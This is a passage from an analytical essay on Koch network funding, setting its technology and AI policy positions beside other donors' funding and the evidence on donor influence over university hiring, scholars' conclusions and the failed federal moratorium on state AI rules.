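| No antitrust break-ups | AFP | Gain | Little direct effect |
| Keep Section 230 | Charles Koch Foundation; AFP Foundation | Gain | Little direct effect |
| Pause state AI rules | AFP | Gain | Gains as a user of AI and an owner of data centres |
| Faster energy permits | AFP | Gain | Gains |
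| Protect encryption | Stand Together | Gain, if they sell secure products | Little direct effect |
| Clear data-use policies | Stand Together | Small cost | Possible small cost |
| No special deals or rules aimed at rivals | Stand Together | Lose a way to gain advantage | Same loss, if it follows the advice |

The positions on platforms have lasted. According to the Tech Transparency Project's *Working the Refs*, the AFP Foundation and other Koch-funded groups filed briefs supporting Google in 2023 in *Gonzalez v. Google*, a Supreme Court case about Section 230. Defending Section 230 isn't the same as defending Google, because the law also protects small sites such as Techdirt.

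Most of the positions suit large technology firms, and those that go against the firms' interests are the weakest in practice. AFP campaigned to influence public officials on antitrust and AI, while Stand Together asked companies to handle data responsibly and left them free to ignore the request. But a group that opposes regulation would probably ask for voluntary change. It is therefore hard to tell from the table whether the positions come from principle or self-interest, because a belief in limited government and a business's wish for fewer rules usually lead to the same position.

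Cases where the two diverge are more useful. In 2020 some companies and trade groups were willing to accept light regulation of privacy and AI to avoid something stricter. Blumenthal said this conceded too much, whereas a lobbyist for those companies would probably have accepted the compromise. But AFP's request for a health care AI version of Operation Warp Speed fits less easily with limited government, because the original relied on huge federal purchases. AFP may have been thinking of the speed rather than the spending.

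The critics' best answer is that sincere beliefs can still be profitable. DeSmog notes that Koch, Inc. expects AI to bring it "substantial economic value", formed a partnership with the software company C3 AI in 2020, and led a $125 million investment in the cloud-computing company Mesosphere. Stand Together and Amazon both sponsored a December 2025 conference in Washington with panels on permitting reform and "energy for AI". These interests give readers a reason to ask for evidence beyond the network's word when it says that a policy would benefit everyone, though they don't show that Blumenthal was insincere.

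### Donors on every side

Defenders of Koch-funded work can also argue that people should judge an argument on its merits, since every side in these debates has donors. The Tech Transparency Project's *About Us* page lists Omidyar Network, Craig Newmark Philanthropies and Open Society Foundations among the project's funders, and says it takes no money from corporations. According to Grantable's *Campaign for Accountability Inc*, which draws on tax filings, the project's parent organisation received $4.4 million in grants from 2020 to 2024. Donors earmarked about $1.3 million of this for the project.

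Oracle, which was suing Google at the time, acknowledged in 2016 that it had funded the project, Fortune (2016) reported. Pixel Envy's *My ‘Not a Shadowy Nonprofit Group’ T-Shirt Has People Asking Questions* could trace only about half of the parent organisation's 2020 contributions. It found no evidence of impropriety, but noted that the parent had not mentioned its own reported Oracle money when it criticised Engine, the Google-funded group, for supporting Google in court against Oracle.

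The watchdog's donors also show how little shared funding proves. One of them, Craigslist founder Craig Newmark, helped pay for the same Techdirt reporting as the Charles Koch Foundation, according to Axios' *Koch group, Craigslist founder come to Techdirt's aid* (2017). Another, Open Society Foundations, has funded the Knight Institute, as has Koch. Counting common grantees, as the watchdog's 2019 study did, would therefore link Koch to the watchdog's own funders.

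Critics have raised similar concerns about funding on the other side of the AI debate. Politico's 2023 investigation *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* described how Open Philanthropy paid for AI fellows in Congress and federal agencies through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, setting aside nearly $3 million for the first group. The foundation was financed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna. Critics feared that the fellows would steer lawmakers towards long-term catastrophic risks and licensing rules that might favour leading AI companies, including Anthropic, in which Moskovitz had invested.

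The answers closely resembled the Koch foundation's. Horizon said it did not pursue particular policy goals or screen applicants for belief in long-term risks. Open Philanthropy said it had played no active role in choosing or placing fellows, and that it also funded people who did not share its concerns. Yet a 2022 Open Philanthropy document had said the programme would consider candidates who shared its interest in catastrophic risks, while also valuing ideological diversity. Agreeing with one funder's politics is not a good enough reason to accept its assurances and reject the other's. There is also secrecy on both sides. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* reported that Public First Action, an AI safety group, had passed at least $5.5 million to political committees without naming the donors.

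A funding source matters more when readers have to take more on trust. Readers can check AFP's claim that 50 sets of state AI rules would raise costs by looking at what the rules require and what companies spend to comply, and the answer doesn't depend on who funds AFP. Funding matters more when a conclusion rests on an expert's judgement, or on a choice of evidence that readers can't easily repeat. It also matters when a legislator counts how many institutes oppose a bill, because six institutes supported by the same donor don't represent six independent views.

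Citing a speaker's donor instead of answering the argument is merely an attack on the speaker. David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, complained of "propaganda money", which Fortune (2025) traced largely to the effective altruism movement, a community of donors and researchers that includes many people worried about rogue AI. Even if he was right about the money, that wouldn't show whether the worry is justified. Techdirt's *USA Today Publishes Yet Another Bogus OpEd Against 230* (2020) pointed out that an opponent's organisation had no known funder except Oracle and remarked that "everybody's gotta make a buck", but it then went through what it considered her errors about Section 230.

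Critics can accept all this and still object when writers hide a funding connection. Popular Information's *How the Koch machine works* gives examples from 2022, when Koch grantees attacked the publication's reporting on the network's opposition to broad sanctions against Russia. Sohrab Ahmari defended the network in The American Conservative without telling readers that the Charles Koch Foundation had given at least $966,600 to the magazine's publisher. Robby Soave of Reason defended it similarly but disclosed that the foundation funded his publisher.

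## What the evidence shows about influence on research and policy

The most detailed evidence about conditions on Koch university grants comes from Florida State and George Mason, two public universities that signed agreements with the Charles Koch Foundation in the 2000s. Both agreements gave the donor a formal role in choosing professors. There is much less evidence on what funded scholars conclude, or on whether advocacy by Koch-backed groups changes policy.

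### Control over hiring

Florida State's 2008 agreement with the Charles Koch Foundation set up an advisory board with a veto over the posts the grant paid for, according to AlterNet's *Investigation Reveals the Extent the Koch Empire Is Willing to Go* (2017). The board consisted of one foundation representative and two economics professors, whom the foundation also appointed. According to a University of Kentucky Senate background paper (2016), the gift also depended on who chaired the department. Florida State's faculty senate, quoted in the paper, concluded in 2011 that the agreement allowed "undue, outside influence" over academic content.

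It is less clear whether the foundation used this power. AlterNet reports that in the first search the board vetoed 34 of the 52 candidates the faculty had put forward. The foundation says its representative could review candidates but never did. Both accounts could be true if the two professors vetoed the candidates, although they owed their seats to the foundation. Any academic search rejects most of its candidates, so the 34 vetoes are weak evidence of the foundation's influence without the board's reasons.

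In spring 2018, a student lawsuit forced George Mason University to hand over gift agreements, as Bethany Letiecq, who led the campus AAUP chapter, recounts in AAUP's *George Mason University’s Donor Problem and the Fight for Transparency*. On 27 April the university's president, Ángel Cabrera, told faculty and students that the agreements "fall short of the standards of academic independence" he expected. He acknowledged that the university had given the foundation "some influence" over hiring and evaluating faculty, according to Truthout's *What’s Wrong With Secret Donor Agreements*. The free-speech group FIRE, which considered the arrangements a threat to academic freedom, dated them to between 2003 and 2011. Some let donors appoint members of the committee overseeing the professorships, and others gave donors a role in creating advisory boards to assess the professors' performance.

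The Charles Koch Foundation replied within days in *An open letter to our current and future university partners* (2018). It said the old agreements had let it recommend candidates but not impose them, and that the faculty had approved some and rejected others. It also said that such input was common at the time, and that it had since dropped the clauses because they were unnecessary and easy to misrepresent. The foundation defended the hiring clauses in some detail, but on performance reviews it said only that no current agreement provided for "advisory review".

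A committee at George Mason then examined 314 agreements that supported faculty positions. It found 44 potential violations in 29 of them (about 9 per cent). The agreements covered every donor, so these figures are not specific to Koch.

A donor can also have leverage without a seat on a committee. In 2016 the foundation and an anonymous donor gave $30 million to George Mason's law school. In return the university agreed to fund twelve new faculty posts for at least ten years, and to tell the donor immediately if the dean, Henry Butler, left. Butler had close ties to Koch. The donor had no vote on his successor, but Letiecq argues that the school risked losing tens of millions of dollars if it parted with him.

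Isaac Kamola, Aaron Supple and Ralph Wilson studied 72 agreements in *From Direct to Diffuse Donor Influence* (2025). Most of the agreements signed through 2013 allowed donors to sit on hiring committees. They argue that the template language adopted afterwards obscures the donor's influence. The journal's editors, Dreiling and García-Caro, went further in *Philanthropy, Public Funding, and the Future of Academic Freedom* (2025), writing that scrutiny had not curtailed the influence at all.

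That conclusion seems too strong. A donor who gives up a place on a hiring committee has lost real power, even if it can still choose which centre directors to support. The study provides stronger evidence that the contracts changed than that the foundation kept the same influence.

The sample is also limited to the 72 agreements available to the researchers, while Koch bodies gave money to 127 universities and colleges in 2023 alone, by Exposed by CMD's count. The money in the published contracts can be a small part of the total. Exposed by CMD found that the foundation gave George Mason and its fund-raising foundation $68.4 million from 2018 to 2022, while the payment schedules in the three agreements it has posted total roughly $12.3 million. If the older contracts mostly became public through lawsuits and records requests, and the newer ones because the foundation chose to post them,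 the contrast between the periods could look sharper than it was.

Coding the contracts also requires judgement. A hiring committee seat is easy to identify, but a clause naming a centre's director may look like donor control to one reader and an ordinary grant to a particular scholar to another. Kamola directs an AAUP centre on academic freedom, according to Trinity College, and he and Wilson had already written a book critical of Koch money on campus. Researchers with no stake in the dispute could check the result by coding the same contracts without knowing their dates.

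There is strong evidence that the foundation influenced hiring in the past. The case that it dictated findings is much weaker, because a contract doesn't show whether a donor used the powers it was given. Letiecq writes that donors influenced scholarship at George Mason, but she gives no example of a result that a donor ordered or suppressed. Emails or testimony about a donor trying to do so would be much better evidence than another contract.

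### Whether grants change conclusions

An earlier study of disclosed contracts, *The Charles Koch Foundation and Contracted Universities* (2019), found that many required universities to employ professors who agreed to promote the foundation's philosophy of minimal business regulation. If that is right, the foundation had little need to change professors' minds. Cary Nelson, a former AAUP president, told Inside Higher Ed that the Kochs could legitimately pay for posts in subjects that interested them but not control the positions the professors took, a distinction that is harder to maintain when universities hire professors for their views.

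Public Citizen's *A Key Cog in Charles Koch’s Master Plan*, published in 2019, is the best-known attempt to measure what funded scholars conclude. It examined 55 public comments that researchers at George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center sent to federal agencies from 2013 to 2018. Susan Dudley, who had overseen federal regulation at the end of George W. Bush's presidency, founded the centre in 2009. The study mainly covers pollution and energy rules and does not cover AI.

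Of the comments that took a view on how strict a specific rule should be, 96 per cent favoured less regulation than the proposal or the status quo. All the comments on broader regulatory policy recommended changes that would reduce future regulation. People with past or present ties to Koch-funded organisations wrote or co-wrote about 41 of the 55 comments (75 per cent).

Public Citizen's summary does not give the number of comments behind the 96 per cent. It could be all 55 only if every comment took a view on a specific rule. With no more than 55 comments in total, 96 per cent means either one exception among 23 to 28 comments or two among 45 to 55, so the centre was very consistent either way.

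But the test was easy to meet. By Public Citizen's description, a scholar who recommended cutting a pollutant by a third when an agency had proposed cutting it by half would count as favouring less regulation than the proposal, even if the scholar wanted a stricter rule than the existing one. The definition of a Koch tie was also broad, since it included past affiliations and Koch money reaches dozens of think tanks and university centres. Because there were only one or two exceptions, authors with Koch ties can't have differed much from any colleagues without such ties who took a view.

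The university did not dispute the counts. It told Washingtonian that the centre's scholars published in respected peer-reviewed journals and that the centre took no money that influenced "the content or conclusions of its work". Tonya Mullins, speaking for the Charles Koch Institute, told Inside Higher Ed that faculty follow their research wherever it leads and called the study a tactic for harassing scholars. Taylor Lincoln, the study's lead author, answered that funders don't need to tell scholars what to write, because the scholars are "undeniably aware of what the Kochs' wishes are".

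Lincoln may be right, but his figures can't show it. Imagine a centre where 25 scholars each write one comment, and 24 of them favour less regulation. Here are two ways that could have come about:

| | Favoured less regulation before the grant | Favour it after the grant | Changed their minds |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Donor chose scholars who already agreed | 24 of 25 | 24 of 25 | 0 |
| Donor's money persuaded them | 10 of 25 | 24 of 25 | 14 |

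Both cases end at 96 per cent. The first is a pure selection effect, and in the second the grant changed 14 minds. Public Citizen counted comments written after the money arrived, so its result is equally consistent with both cases.

To tell whether the grants changed scholars' views or went to scholars who already held them, a researcher would need each scholar's earlier views and a comparison group of similar unfunded scholars, ideally applicants who narrowly missed out. If 10 of 25 scholars in each group favoured less regulation at the start, and several years later 24 did in the funded group but still only 10 in the unfunded group, that would be good evidence that the grants mattered. If the number rose to 24 in both groups, something else probably changed their minds. Other academics' comments on the same proposed rules would show how unusual the centre was, but not why.

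Existing records allow an easier test. The centre's gifts from the Charles Koch Foundation ranged from $50,000 in 2013 to $546,840 in 2018, according to *The Regulatory Studies Center* (Lowe, 2021), a critical report by an undergraduate at the university. The centre also publishes a list of its *Public Comments & Testimonies*, so other researchers could recode the comments year by year. If the comments' conclusions were already almost unanimous in 2013, the larger gifts that followed can't have changed them much. The test would still be imperfect, because the centre had other donors, including the ExxonMobil Foundation and the Searle Freedom Trust.

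The money would still matter even if there were only a selection effect. Without it, the same 24 sceptics might have written five comments between them, and an agency would have seen less of their side. Public Citizen's complaint about labelling is also reasonable. Dudley had described her centre's work as "objective" and "unbiased", whereas Public Citizen is open about generally favouring regulation, though its own comments would probably look just as one-sided.

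### Whether advocacy changes policy

Even a large volume of comments may do little to change a rule. In the Mercatus Center's *When Will They Listen?*, Stuart Shapiro of Rutgers University found that agencies often make changes when commenters ask for clearer wording, but much less often when they ask for a different policy. Agencies occasionally credit outside researchers. Lowe reports that under President Trump, the Environmental Protection Agency sharply lowered its estimate of the damage done by each ton of carbon dioxide and credited researchers at the George Washington centre with a key argument for doing so. This is much stronger evidence of influence than a resemblance between a paper and a policy, though it doesn't concern technology.

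The moratorium is the easiest AI proposal to trace. Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, said he had suggested the idea in a 2024 paper, using the Internet Tax Freedom Act as a precedent. AFP cited the same precedent to the White House in March 2025. That May, the House Energy and Commerce Committee released a budget bill that included a moratorium. Thierer praised the text but said he had written none of it, according to R Street's *Love it or hate it, the AI moratorium will be back*.

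The documented link between the Koch network and R Street is a modest $215,908 that Stand Together Trust gave the institute in 2024. The payment does not establish that the trust requested or funded Thierer's paper. AI companies and their investors also had obvious reasons of their own to want fewer state laws.

The House passed the bill, which included a ten-year moratorium, by a single vote on 22 May. The Senate voted 99–1 on 1 July to remove the moratorium. Marsha Blackburn, whom AFP had targeted over antitrust in 2019, led the amendment. The margin exaggerates the opposition, because Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main champion in the Senate, voted to drop it once its defeat was clear. Thierer wrote that the defeat would "hobble" Americans' ability to benefit from AI.

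Supporters tried again that December, but House leaders failed to get a similar measure into the annual defence bill. President Trump then signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law, and states were still enforcing their AI laws in late 2026. California's SB 53, in force since January, requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents.

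The proposed moratorium, which AFP supported, went from a think-tank paper to a House-passed bill in about a year, and then failed. Critics can fairly say that Thierer and AFP helped put it on the agenda. Critics would need drafts or testimony from the committee staff who wrote it to show that Thierer and AFP were the reason it got into the House bill.

AFP was on the winning side of the fight over the technology antitrust bills of 2021–2022. Exposed by CMD credited Mercatus papers with helping to keep the bills in committee in 2021, but the House Judiciary Committee approved its package that June. In January 2022 the Senate Judiciary Committee voted 16–6 for the American Innovation and Choice Online Act, which would have stopped the largest platforms from favouring their own products. The bill died because Senate leaders never brought it to a full Senate vote. Public Citizen found that the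 technology companies lobbied heavily, and they had far more at stake than AFP.

Stopping a bill is also much easier than passing one. Most bills in Congress die without any organised campaign against them, so a group that opposes new regulation often gets the result it wants whether or not it had any effect. The moratorium was a harder test because its supporters needed Congress to act.

Researchers could learn more if AFP's campaigns had reached only some legislators. Its 2019 antitrust advertisements targeted the whole Senate Judiciary Committee, which left no members for comparison. If AFP had advertised in a randomly chosen half of the members' home states, researchers could compare how the two groups of senators voted in 2022.
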